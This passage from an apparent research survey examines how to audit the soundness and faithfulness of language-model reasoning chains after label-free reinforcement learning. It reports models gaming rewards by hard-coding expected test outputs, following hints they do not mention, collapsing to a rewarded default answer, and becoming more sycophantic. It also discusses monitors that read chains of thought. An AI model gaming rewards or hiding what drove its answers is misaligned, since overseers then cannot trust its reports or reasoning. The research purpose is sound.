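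The auditor should measure a and b separately for each of the three models, because training may change how convincing an unsound chain looks. This requires a sample of expert-labeled chains from each model, plus planted errors. The planted errors should include the kinds that training is likely to spread, which for vote training means invalid methods the model uses repeatedly as well as isolated slips. Planted-error tests take modest compute. Those by Taşaltı and colleagues used about a sixth of the tokens that their main judge used to compare older and newer models.

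Audits need to report results for right and wrong answers separately. If a judge ignores the chain and accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a rise in accuracy from 40% to 60% raises overall acceptance from 50% to 65%, even if no step has improved. For a vote-trained model, it also helps to separate wrong answers that match the vote from other wrong answers. Judges may be too lenient with the first group, since its chains often support the shared wrong answer consistently. Showing the judge one step at a time, with only the text before it, hides the final answer unless the chain has already stated it.

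Long chains can distort an audit because the judge may run out of tokens before giving a verdict. Gemma 4 gave no verdict in 33% to 54% of its checks on Qwen3.5's long solutions to competition problems. Gemma 4's verdicts gave an average gap of 5.7 points between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64, compared with 1.4 for Qwen3.6's verdicts on the same solutions. Counting the unfinished checks as approvals would remove 93% of Gemma 4's gap. An auditor should report missing verdicts separately and repeat the audit with a larger token limit.

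Checking one step at a time avoids very long inputs but lets false alarms accumulate. At o4-mini's false-alarm rate of 10.4% per step, a sound 13-step chain would have a 76% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent, and a sound 26-step chain would have a 94% chance. A model that learns to write longer chains would then seem less sound. The share of wrong steps has the opposite weakness, because a model can lower it by adding trivial true steps. Reporting both the number and the share of wrong steps per chain, and comparing chains of similar length, makes both distortions visible.

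The set of correctly answered questions also changes during training, which can distort measurements of soundness. Suppose a test has 100 rollouts on easy questions and 100 on hard ones, and 90% of correct-answer chains are sound on the easy questions but only 50% on the hard ones. Before training, 80 easy and 10 hard rollouts are correct, so 86% of the correct-answer chains are sound. After training, 90 easy and 60 hard rollouts are correct, and only 74% of the chains are sound. Soundness appears to drop although it has not changed on either kind of question. Auditors can avoid this error by comparing chains question by question where the models before and after training both answer correctly, and by reporting newly solved questions separately.

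## What have audits of chains found before and after label-free training?

No published study appears to have fully audited the soundness of a model's reasoning chains both before and after label-free training. Researchers who train on votes or confidence mostly track accuracy, agreement and response length. One paper includes a judge's scores for chains from a vote-trained model, but none for the same model before training. Rahman and colleagues studied answer support in much more detail, but in models trained with an answer key or with a reward they do not specify.

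### A judge's scores after vote training

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, compared two label-free ways of training Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One was the majority-vote reward. The other was their own method, OM-GRPO, which rewards each answer according to how common it is and leaves the tokens of the final answer out of the update. An evaluator read the models' chains on AIME 2025 problems and rated three qualities:

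| Training | Correctness | Informativeness | Answer support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 77.78% | 68.89% | 50.00% |
| OM-GRPO | 89.29% | 80.95% | 80.00% |

The correctness scores cannot be the share of sound chains, because both models got fewer than 5% of AIME 2025 answers right. A sound chain leads to the right answer, so a response with a sound chain either gives that answer or gives one that the chain does not support. Under 5% of OM-GRPO's responses had right answers and 20% had unsupported ones, so at most about 25% of its chains could be sound, far below its correctness score of 89%. The score may instead be the share of correct steps, which can be high even when nearly every chain contains an error. Otherwise, the evaluator was very lenient.

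Ye and colleagues do not name the evaluator or give the number of chains. The percentages are consistent with a sample as small as ten chains per model, with 45 steps in one set and 84 in the other, but also with larger samples. With ten chains per model, 5 chains from one model and 8 from the other would support the answer, and a gap that large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

The audit also has no scores for the original model or for one trained with an answer key. It suggests that vote training produces worse chains than OM-GRPO, but vote training could still have improved on the original model's chains. The audit doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the answer tokens either, because OM-GRPO also changes the reward and has the model compare pairs of its own solutions.

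### Correct working with a wrong answer

Part of the gap in answer support may come from errors in the final answers rather than in the chains. In one example from Ye and colleagues, a vote-trained model was asked to add the two x-values at which a graph has vertical asymptotes. It solved the equation correctly and added −2/3 and −1 to get −5/3, but gave 1 as its final answer.

Rahman and colleagues show two responses by Qwen2.5-3B from step 846 of vote training on science questions. One chain correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 g of sucrose. The other correctly derives the maximum speed of a wheel as τ₀/k, where τ₀ is the driving torque and k measures the resistance. Yet both responses give 0 as the final answer and earn the full reward.

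In the run by Ye and colleagues, the vote-trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base eventually answered 1 to almost every question. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of training problems whose answer is 1, while the reward kept rising. The researchers compared the model with its starting point and found that the probabilities of answer tokens changed sharply, while those of reasoning tokens changed much more slowly.

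They attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the original model, which adds up over tokens. Suppose each changed token adds 0.5 to the penalty. Changing a two-token answer then adds 1, while rewriting 300 tokens of reasoning adds 150, and either change can produce the same agreement. They also tested keeping the answer tokens in the update at a reduced weight. Training remained stable at a quarter of the normal weight, slowly deteriorated at half and quickly collapsed at three-quarters.

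A collapse in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much soundness a model has lost. The earlier calculation for a wrong vote assumed that α_v is close to zero, meaning that sound chains almost never end in the wrong voted answer. Training can break that assumption by teaching the model to write the popular answer after any chain. Once all chains end in the answer 1, α_v and β_v both equal 1, and the vote no longer favours either sound or unsound chains. The three printed responses show that a model can still produce correct working after it stops giving correct answers, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they do not show how often this happens.

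### Which models improved with weak rewards

Rahman and colleagues tested several Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on mathematics, science and graph problems. The graph problems are computer-generated puzzles, such as finding the largest island on a grid. For each model, the researchers kept only problems that it solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. They then weakened the reward in three ways:

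- Scarce data: an answer key for as few as 8 problems.
- Noisy rewards: an answer key in which some answers are wrong.
- Proxy rewards: the majority vote or self-certainty, with no answer key.

When trained on 8 mathematics problems with an answer key, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to come within 1% of its highest training reward, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 29.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its own highest reward in 55 steps, but its accuracy rose by only 10.8 points. The researchers conclude that Llama largely memorised the answers, while Qwen learned methods that worked on other problems.

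The noisy answer keys resemble wrong votes because each wrong answer was the model's own most common mistake on that problem. Unlike votes, these answers stayed fixed throughout training. The Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the key wrong. Llama did worse on these subjects once half of the key was wrong, as did Qwen on graph problems. On mathematics, Llama's training reward was nearly the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests it learned false answers almost as easily as true ones.

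Only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with the majority-vote reward, and it did so on both mathematics and science. Training on self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Even on mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 200 steps.

Other experiments had more successes. Roy and colleagues trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 models on votes and saw large gains in mathematics at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with self-certainty. Training length may explain part of the conflict, since Rahman and colleagues describe failures that appeared in long runs. The subject may also matter, because the failures they describe for general-purpose Qwen models were on science questions, not mathematics.

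### Answer support in Qwen and Llama

Rahman and colleagues first checked whether Llama learned so little because its responses were too similar. They had GPT-4o sort 16 responses to each problem by solution strategy. Llama's responses were more diverse than Qwen's, even after its training reward had levelled off.

Their diversity score depends more on how evenly a model uses its strategies than on how many it has. A model that uses two strategies eight times each scores the maximum of 1, while one that uses four strategies 10, 2, 2 and 2 times scores only 0.64. Llama may therefore have divided its responses more evenly among strategies without having more of them.

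The researchers then had OpenAI's o3 model judge whether each chain supported its answer, using three levels:

- Aligned (1): the chain forms a coherent argument that would lead to the stated answer. Small algebra slips are acceptable, and the answer itself may be wrong.
- Partially aligned (0.5): the chain moves towards the answer but has major gaps or serious errors.
- Misaligned (0): the chain contradicts the answer, or the answer looks like a guess.

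The rubric measures whether a chain supports its final answer, not whether its reasoning is sound, although serious errors can count against a chain under the middle level. The correct sucrose calculation followed by a final answer of 0 would score 0.

Llama had much lower answer support than the Qwen models on mathematics, even when the judge considered only responses with correct answers. But these curves come from training on 8 problems with an answer key, so they are not an audit of vote training. Memorisation is also especially easy in that setting because every batch contains the same 8 problems, and the researchers measured support on those same problems.

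The difference did not extend to the other subjects. On science, all the models had high answer support. On graph problems, Llama and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had similar support, although the Qwen model learned more. Rahman and colleagues therefore combined the two measures by calculating diversity among aligned responses only. The model that learned most scored highest on this combined measure in all three subjects. But they chose it after neither of its parts worked alone, and they had only two or three models per subject, so it needs testing on new models.

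The measurements are also imprecise because each point on the curves comes from 16 responses to each of 8 problems. A support rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 4 points if the 128 verdicts were independent, and about 18 points if all responses to a problem had the same verdict.

To check the judge, the researchers compared its labels with those of two other models. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 with one and 0.65 with the other. The researchers also report fair agreement with a small human check. But the comparison with other models used only 16 responses, all by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so it did not test whether the judges agreed about Llama's chains, on which the main finding depends.

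### Preparing Llama before vote training

Rahman and colleagues next tried to make Llama learn better by giving it additional training before reinforcement learning. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Base, which has no instruction tuning, and tested two methods separately and together. One was continued pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The other was fine-tuning on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either long reasoning traces followed by solutions or the solutions alone. They kept only problems whose traces had a correct final answer.

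They then trained all four versions with each kind of weak reward. The results with the majority-vote reward were:

| | Fine-tuned on solutions alone | Fine-tuned on traces and solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra pretraining | No gain, or a decline | Modest gain |
| Extra pretraining on mathematics | No substantial gain | Largest gain |

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the ready-made instruction-tuned version, did not improve either, so extensive general tuning could not replace the reasoning traces. Extra pretraining made the traces much more helpful but did little without them.

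Fine-tuning on traces also raised answer support compared with fine-tuning on solutions alone. The version with both traces and extra pretraining had the highest support. Rahman and colleagues do not state which weak reward they were using when they measured this. The curves show that preparation changed answer support, but not whether vote training then raised or lowered it.

### Does answer support make vote training work?

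Rahman and colleagues argue that answer support is what allows a model to learn from weak rewards. Of the four model versions in their experiment, the one with the highest support gained the most. This is better evidence than a comparison of Qwen with Llama, because all four versions have the same architecture and started from the same base model.

But the preparation changed much more than support. The traces contained about 1 billion tokens of training text, compared with 0.27 billion for the solutions alone, and the model learned from them to work through a problem at length before answering. The solutions also contained reasoning. The printed example calculates a limit in five numbered steps, which would probably count as aligned under the judge's rubric. Both groups therefore learned from text that supported its answers, and the longer exploration before the solution may explain the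 difference.

Better preparation could also have two separate effects: it could make the majority answer correct on more problems, which would help vote training, and it could make the chains clearer. Answer support and success with vote training would then rise together, even if neither caused the other.

The science results also count against the idea that high support is enough. Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct science responses had high answer support in the answer-key run, yet the model collapsed when trained on science with votes. Those measurements left out incorrect responses, which strongly affect a vote, so low support in other responses could still have caused the failure.

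A direct test would vary how well the steps support the answer while holding the accuracy of the votes constant. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on traces with the same lengths and answers, but replace some steps in one set with steps that do not lead to the answer. They would then pick checkpoints where the two copies' majority answers are equally accurate and train both on votes. The copy trained on intact traces should gain more if support matters in itself, whereas the two should gain about the same amount if vote accuracy explains the effect.

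### Evidence outside mathematics

In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained models on votes for medical multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 63.5% to 67.1%, but majority-vote accuracy did not improve, and the responses became much less varied.

The researchers trained the same model on the same AMC mathematics problems in two formats to test whether medicine or the multiple-choice format was responsible. Accuracy rose steadily with free-form answers, but with four options it rose at first and later collapsed. With free-form answers, the individual rewards were also right much more often than the voted answer, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong vote. This advantage almost disappeared with four options.

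The experiment confirms in real training that a small set of options makes wrong votes more harmful. Fan and colleagues attribute this to different flawed chains arriving at the same wrong option. This is very plausible, but the comparison used only rewards and answers, so it does not show whether the chains were flawed or whether some, as in the sucrose example, had correct working but a final choice that didn't follow from it.

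For tasks that combine images and text, people have checked the reasoning behind correct answers only before training. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 correct answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on each of six benchmarks. Some correct answers on every benchmark had mistakes in their reasoning, and the problem was worst on MathVision, which consists of visual mathematics problems. The paper also prints individual examples from before and after training with its own method, but these cannot show whether the share of flawed chains changed.

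### The comparison that is missing

Training with an answer key has received more attention than label-free training. Wen and colleagues compared judgments of chains from before and after such training. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar audit, in which GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning in correct responses at several points during training. Reasoning quality improved considerably early on for problems the model could learn from but stayed low for many of the others, a difference that an average over all problems would hide.

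Tracking individual steps during training is also practical. *FaithRL* (2026) charts the shares of faithful and unfaithful steps in three training runs, including one with GRPO, and separates successful responses from unsuccessful ones. The same charts for a vote-trained model would show whether unfaithful steps in its rewarded chains became more or less common during training.

Studies of vote training usually examine only the final answer. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's agreement on AIME 2024 rose much faster when it was trained with votes than with an answer key, then reached its limit around when accuracy stopped improving. Roy and colleagues tracked response length but found it a poor guide, because their 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models produced chains of similar length despite very different accuracy.

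No audit has yet made the comparison outlined earlier, of step soundness in one model before training, after label-free training and after answer-key training. Such an audit should include checkpoints from before any collapse, when the label-free model is still improving. There appears to be no audit of step soundness, even at a single point in training, for confidence rewards such as Intuitor's or for EMPO's reward for answers with the same meaning.

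Ye and colleagues already have most of what a small before-and-after audit would need, because they tested the original, vote-trained and key-trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. AIME 2025 is a poor test for this purpose, since a model with 2% accuracy produces only about 10 correct answers in 480 attempts. On MATH-500, the three versions scored 46.9%, 59.6% and 68.3%, so four attempts per problem would give more than 900 chains with correct answers from each version.

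## Do the written steps cause the answer?

An audit grades the text of a chain, so it cannot show whether the model used that text to reach its answer. If the chain does not influence the answer, rewarding the answer during training can favour sound chains only when something else affects both, such as whether the model recognised the problem.

### Four ways to disturb a chain

To test for influence, researchers change the chain and see whether the answer changes too. There are four common tests:

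- Early answering: cut the chain short and make the model answer at once.
- Adding mistakes: alter a step, for example from 3 + 2 = 5 to 3 + 2 = 6, and see whether the error reaches the answer.
- Filler: replace reasoning with meaningless text of the same length.
- Scrambling: keep every line but shuffle the order.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in reasoning chains by a Gemma model, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Altered wording carried through to the answer in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while altered numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on multistep arithmetic from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Of the variation their statistical model explained, 98.8% came from how hard the task was for the model and 0.8% from the kind of alteration. The chain therefore seems to matter most where the model cannot reach the answer without it. But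 a low rate does not establish that the answer was independent of the chain, because the model may have corrected the altered step as it continued.

Cutting a chain can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to its content. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide when to speak. When it should have stayed silent, it spoke 23% of the time with a chain and 99% of the time without one. Cutting the chain short changed many decisions, but using neutral filler of matching length instead changed even more. Much of the apparent dependence on the chain therefore came from disrupting the reasoning format. Decisions were closer to the originals with the first half of the real chain than with filler, so the content also had a modest effect.

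### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues turned early answering into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). For a chain of T tokens, let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer when it sees only the first k tokens. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum covers every cut from k = 1 to T. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. It equals H(m) − ½H(p_k) − ½H(p_T), where m is the midpoint of the two probabilities and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With base-2 logarithms, JS runs from 0 to 1.

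Suppose a chain has 100 tokens, and the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 20% until some point and 90% from then on. The divergence between 20% and 90% is 0.993 − ½(0.722 + 0.469) = 0.397, so CIR depends on how many cuts fall before that point:

| When the answer settles | Cuts that change the probability | CIR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chain begins | 0 | 0 |
| At token 10 | 9 | 0.036 |
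| At token 90 | 89 | 0.354 |

In the second case, the answer is fixed after a tenth of the chain, so CIR is close to zero. Yet the answer depends on the first ten tokens, which raise its probability from 20% to 90%. CIR combines whether the answer depends on the chain with how late in the chain that dependence occurs. A model therefore gets a low score if it never needed the chain, but also if it solves the problem in one line and uses the next nine to check the solution.

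The companion measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could get an answer from the chain. A program deletes the answer from the chain. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then works out an answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results match and 0 otherwise. Like answer support, SR does not require the reasoning to be valid, and a chain can pass with some steps missing.

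### What answer-key training does to both

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on 40 computer-generated tasks, including geometry, ciphers and small Sudoku puzzles, with 20,000 examples of each. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. If training had no consistent effect on CIR, CIR would fall on about half the tasks, so these counts suggest that answer-key training is unreliable rather than generally harmful. More worryingly, CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means that cutting the chain barely changed the answer.

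A second experiment also suggests that the model did not need those chains. The researchers repeated the training but told the model to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, direct answering was about 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, training with a chain was 18 points better. In one extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B learned to fill the reasoning section for a number puzzle with "reasoning process here", copied from its instructions.

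Both measures rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. With smaller gains, SR fell on 63% of tasks. The 50-point threshold is not firm. Training on the hardest level of the MATH problems raised accuracy by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. A likely explanation is that these problems are hard to solve without writing out the steps, so the reward strengthens chains that the model uses. Where a shortcut works, the model earns the same reward whether or not it uses the chain.

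Light fine-tuning reversed much of the loss. The researchers chose eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and fine-tuned the model on reasoning chains from OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers removed. After 64 such examples and the usual reinforcement learning, CIR was about 0.4, versus 0.05 without fine-tuning, and SR was about 0.65, versus less than 0.1. Accuracy was also higher. Adding CIR or SR to the reward raised both measures without examples from a stronger model and kept accuracy about the same.

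### Chains that are easier to monitor

Training can make a chain reveal more about what influenced the answer without making the model rely on the chain more. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, put hints about the answer into prompts and had a second model, the monitor, judge from the chain whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced responses that the monitor flags by the share of uninfluenced responses that it clears. If those shares are 80% and 75%, the score is 0.60.

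Researchers trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on different subjects, rewarding only correctness and format. Most of the improvement came early. Averaged over the two models, training on mathematics raised the score by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but the score later fell to 0.04 below that peak. Training on varied data or on following detailed instructions worked best.

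Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to sharpening and to greater attention to the prompt. Models whose responses had lower entropy were usually easier to monitor. The score also rose with attention from the chain and the answer to the prompt, but fell as attention from the answer to the chain increased. These are correlations across training checkpoints, and attention does not establish what caused an answer.

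One of their tests partly conflicts with this explanation. They swapped the conclusion at the end of a chain and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that were easier to monitor also followed the swapped conclusions more closely on most tasks, which suggests they relied more on the chain. The relationship was less consistent in the smaller model.

Xiong and colleagues also found that chains were less revealing on harder tests, while Jia and Mu found that chains mattered more to the answer on harder tasks. Both can be true because an answer can depend heavily on a chain that never mentions the hint behind one of its steps.

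### Answers that settle too early

A hint or a flaw in the reward can fix an answer before the model has done any reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, created this situation in three ways with hard mathematics problems:

- The prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number, which was correct.
- The correct answer appeared as the question's index number, and the model learned during training to copy it.
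- Training rewarded any answer divisible by 5, as well as the correct one.

One study counted a response as a shortcut if its answer passed with a hint or flaw in place but failed without it. The study forced the model to answer after each step and measured how concentrated its probabilities were for the first token of the answer. In shortcut responses the model was usually confident from the start, while in the others its confidence grew as it worked.

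Average confidence over the chain separated shortcut responses from faithful ones well. For Qwen2.5-3B, a random shortcut response scored higher than a random faithful one 78% of the time with the professor's hint, 87% with the index number and over 90% with the flawed reward. On code problems, the figures were between 64% and 77%. GPT-4o was worse at spotting shortcuts by reading the chains, because the text often looked plausible. Early confidence is weaker evidence of a shortcut on easy questions, which a model may be able to answer without working through the steps, but the researchers had filtered those out of the mathematics set.

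In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used a related signal to change training. Their method, ProFIL, defines the commitment point as the first step after which the model, if forced to answer, answers correctly. If that is step 4 of 10, the later steps make up (10 − 4)/(10 − 1), or 67%, of the chain on their scale. They trained a small classifier to recognise these later steps from the original model's internal activations. During GRPO, any rollout whose average classifier score is too high gets zero reward and has no influence on the update.

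On LiveCodeBench programming problems, the share of chains that the classifier flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A GPT-4.1 judge that never saw the classifier's scores rated 73% of chains as faithful, up from 49%. Penalising length, by contrast, raised the flagged share to 37.4%, so shortening chains does not by itself remove redundant steps. On GSM8K and a general knowledge test, the classifier flagged at most 8 chains in 500 before the filter, so there was little to remove.

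The effect on accuracy is unclear. On LiveCodeBench, the filtered run had a higher peak during training (37% compared with 30%) but scored lower in the final test (18.3% compared with 21.4%). Parekh and Goyal ran each condition only once.

The commitment point can also come from luck. On a question with four options, a model that guessed independently at each of five steps would pick the right option at least once 76% of the time, and every later step would count as redundant under the definition. Forced guesses in the same chain are probably similar, so the real rate of lucky hits should be lower. The researchers acknowledge that finding a correct answer early does not prove that the visible steps caused it.

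### Rewarding reliance on the chain

If a model is rewarded directly for depending on its chain, it may find an easier way to earn the reward than reasoning better. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added several such rewards to answer-key training of Gemma-3-4B on a logic task and a number-placement game. Compared with training on the answer key alone, adding the CIR reward cut the average chain from 1,890 tokens to 316 and the share of informative steps from 52% to 31%. This is understandable because the formula gives a chain a high score if every shortened version is useless for predicting the answer. Rewarding sensitivity to inserted mistakes made models explore fewer calculations and correct themselves less often.

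The CIR reward succeeded in the earlier experiments, which this result seems to contradict. The difference is small on the tasks used for training, where accuracy was 32.5% with the CIR reward and 34.5% with the answer key alone. It is larger on five unfamiliar tasks, where the CIR-trained model scored 34.2%, below both the model trained on the answer key alone (41.8%) and the untrained model (37.0%).

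The alternative, CRoS, scrambles the chain so that no line disappears. Its score is

F = ℓ(original chain) − average ℓ(scrambled chains)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer. The researchers used two random reorderings of each chain and computed ℓ with a frozen copy of the original model. They then ranked the correct rollouts in each group by F and gave higher-ranked ones a larger reward. Because the frozen model supplies the probabilities, F measures how much that model needs the order of the steps, which may differ from what the trained model needs. A useful chain whose lines work in any order would also score near zero.

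CRoS reached 46.8% on the unfamiliar tasks, five points above the answer key alone. The advantage shrinks in a larger sample from the same models, with at least 128 responses per problem, where accuracy was 45.8% and 44.2%. The researchers also had a judge check the chains, which makes it possible to work out how often a correct answer came with an approved chain:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an approved chain | Approved share of correct answers |
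|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 15.3% | 42.5% |
| Answer key | 44.2% | 18.8% | 42.5% |
| Answer key and CIR | 34.0% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Answer key and CRoS | 45.8% | 19.4% | 42.4% |

The last column barely changes. Training with the answer key produced more correct answers, but neither it nor rewarding dependence on the chain made the chains behind correct answers more likely to pass. The judge, R1-distill, often missed altered numbers in the tests by Taşaltı and colleagues, and the trained models may have solved harder questions. Still, these figures provide no evidence that greater reliance on the chain made reasoning sounder.

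Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, changed the training update instead of the reward. They trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to follow the hint but rarely mentioned it. As training continued, changing the hint in the prompt affected the answer increasingly more than changing it in the chain of thought did. In their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, only positions in the chain contribute directly to parameter updates. This made the model mention hints more often and follow wrong ones less.

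They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only in the test. CoT Gradient did not make the model follow the hints less often, but its chains kept showing the hints' influence. With ordinary training, the chains showed that influence less and less. Accuracy without hints was about the same.

Mendi and Bent, by contrast, gave correct decisions a 30% bonus if cutting the chain changed the decision, but dependence on the chain did not increase. They suggest that a model could get the bonus by needing some text in the reasoning section, whatever it contained. Results also varied more between repeated runs of the same method than between methods, which is a reason for caution about the many experiments here with a single run.

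### Used but unsound, sound but unused

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends research both on whether chains reflect how a model reached its answer and on whether they are valid. CIR does not measure validity. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by striking out the sixes at token 90 of a 100-token chain, and the probability it gives 1/4 rises from 20% before that step to 90% afterwards. CIR is high, at 0.354 (as in the table above), and a reader who struck out the sixes would also get 1/4. The model used the chain, but the method is invalid. Now suppose another model has memorised the answer and gives it 90% from the start. It correctly divides the numerator and denominator by 16, so every step is sound, but CIR is zero.

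The first case also occurs in real experiments, because a model has used an unsound chain whenever an inserted error changes its answer. In another experiment by Jia and colleagues, models had to repair faulty code and earned rewards for passing visible tests. Many learned to hard-code the expected outputs. CoT Gradient made this plan appear in the models' chains far more often but did not stop the hard-coding.

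Relying more on its chain of reasoning can make a model easier to mislead. CRoS raised the share of chains that acknowledged an influential hint from 20.2% in the untrained model to 34.0%. But it also raised a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a suggestion, from 0.106 to 0.218, and made the model less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that depends more on its chain is also more easily influenced by whatever enters it.

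### What carries over to votes and confidence

No published study appears to have tested whether chains cause the answer both before and after label-free training. Rahman and colleagues had a judge read the chains to measure their support for the answer, but did not alter the chains. Claims about how vote and confidence rewards affect causal faithfulness are therefore inferred from other experiments.

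Early in training, rewarding agreement with the voted answer can produce nearly the same updates as rewarding agreement with an answer key, so it probably has the same uneven effect on CIR while the updates stay similar. A rollout that guesses the voted answer and then justifies it gets the same reward as one that derives it.

An answer key can also reward a guess, but only if the guess is correct, whereas a majority vote rewards whichever answer is most common. Suppose a weak model is told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then asked for the ball's price. In 6 of 16 rollouts, it immediately settles on the tempting answer, 10 cents, and writes a justification. In the other 10, it works through the problem, reaching the correct answer of 5 cents in five rollouts and making a different mistake in each of the other five. The vote gives each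 guess an advantage of +1.29 and each worked solution −0.77. A key would give each of the five correct derivations +1.48 and every other rollout −0.67.

Voting favours guessing in this way only if guesses agree with each other more often than derived answers do. Althoubi's results suggest that they often don't, since wrong answers matched more often with reasoning switched on. The risk should be greatest when a question has few answer options, because independent guesses then often match. Fan and colleagues found that training on votes collapsed on four-option mathematics questions, but they did not test whether the model had guessed.

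The experiment that rewarded any answer divisible by 5 is the closest available parallel to a wrong vote, because it rewarded wrong answers that a model could give without solving the problem. That training led to early commitment, and a vote that keeps rewarding one default answer could do the same. After a complete collapse, when every rollout ends in 0 whatever its chain contains, the answer cannot depend on the chain, and CIR is close to zero.

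Confidence rewards may favour early commitment more directly. One is based on negative entropy, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues treat high negative entropy for the answer early in a chain as a warning sign. Suppose a model's entropy averages 0.4 per token while it is working and 0.1 once it has settled on an answer and is only explaining it. Over 100 tokens, settling after 10 gives a reward of −0.13, while settling after 90 gives −0.37. The early answer would get the higher reward, although CIR would be far higher for the late one.

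That example assumes that text explaining a settled answer is more predictable than text working one out. This is plausible, since models easily become more confident in text they repeat, but nobody appears to have measured it under these rewards. Confidence training can also remove the steps that come after the model has settled on an answer, as it did at first in the polynomial example from *No Free Lunch*. A reward on answer tokens alone, such as the answer margin in RLSF, would favor certainty at the end of the chain, regardless of when the model became certain.

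Some of the remedies could work without an answer key. CoT Gradient leaves the rollouts and rewards unchanged, so it could be used with majority-vote rewards without modification. OM-GRPO, the label-free method of Ye and colleagues, already does something similar by leaving answer tokens out of the update. ProFIL would need a substitute for the correct answer when it labels commitment points. Using the voted answer would let it detect early agreement with the majority. But when the vote is wrong, ProFIL could also discard chains that reached the wrong answer early and keep those that reached it late.

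Researchers could run a direct test on the same models as a before-and-after audit of soundness. They could cut each chain at several points, use filler of matching length as a control, and record the probability the model assigns to its own final answer, which would require no answer key. They should report questions where the vote was right separately from questions where it was wrong. Early commitment to a correct answer may reflect knowledge, but early commitment to a wrong voted answer would be evidence that the vote had rewarded a guess.

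## Can agreement be measured on steps instead of answers?

Voting on final answers gives every step in a rollout the same score. Several newer methods evaluate partial chains instead. They check which answers a step leads to, whether different continuations of a partial chain agree, or whether separate rollouts reach the same intermediate results. Some of these methods need no answer key, and others could use the voted answer as the key.

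### Scoring a step by where it leads

The simplest design cuts a chain after a given step and has a model finish it several times. Math-Shepherd, as *ExTra* (2026) describes it, automated the scoring of steps in this way. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives two versions of the score for K continuations:

soft score = (continuations that reach the correct answer) / K

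hard score = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0

*SCAN* (2025) describes sampling eight continuations per step for 7,500 competition problems with known answers. Developers generally use scores from this kind of sampling to train a process reward model (PRM), although *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) presents a step scorer that needs no answer key.

Without a key, the voted answer can serve as the target. If six of eight continuations from a step reach it, the step's soft score is 0.75. Suppose a worker cuts a 12-metre rope into 3-metre pieces, and each cut takes 2 minutes. The work takes 6 minutes, because 4 pieces need only 3 cuts. Four imaginary steps show what the score can and cannot detect:

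| Voted answer | Step | Valid | What the eight continuations do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes (right) | 4 pieces need 3 cuts | yes | Six answer 6, two multiply wrongly | 0.75 |
| 6 minutes (right) | 12 ÷ 3 = 5 pieces | no | Six correct the slip and answer 6, two do not | 0.75 |
| 8 minutes (wrong) | 4 pieces need 4 cuts | no | All eight answer 8 | 1.00 |
| 8 minutes (wrong) | 4 pieces need 3 cuts | yes | All eight answer 6 | 0.00 |

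The score measures how likely the model is to reach the target from that point. An arithmetic slip that later steps repair can score as well as a valid step. An answer key would not change how such slips score, but it would reverse the last two scores. If every rollout misreads the problem in the same way, the misreading scores 1.0.

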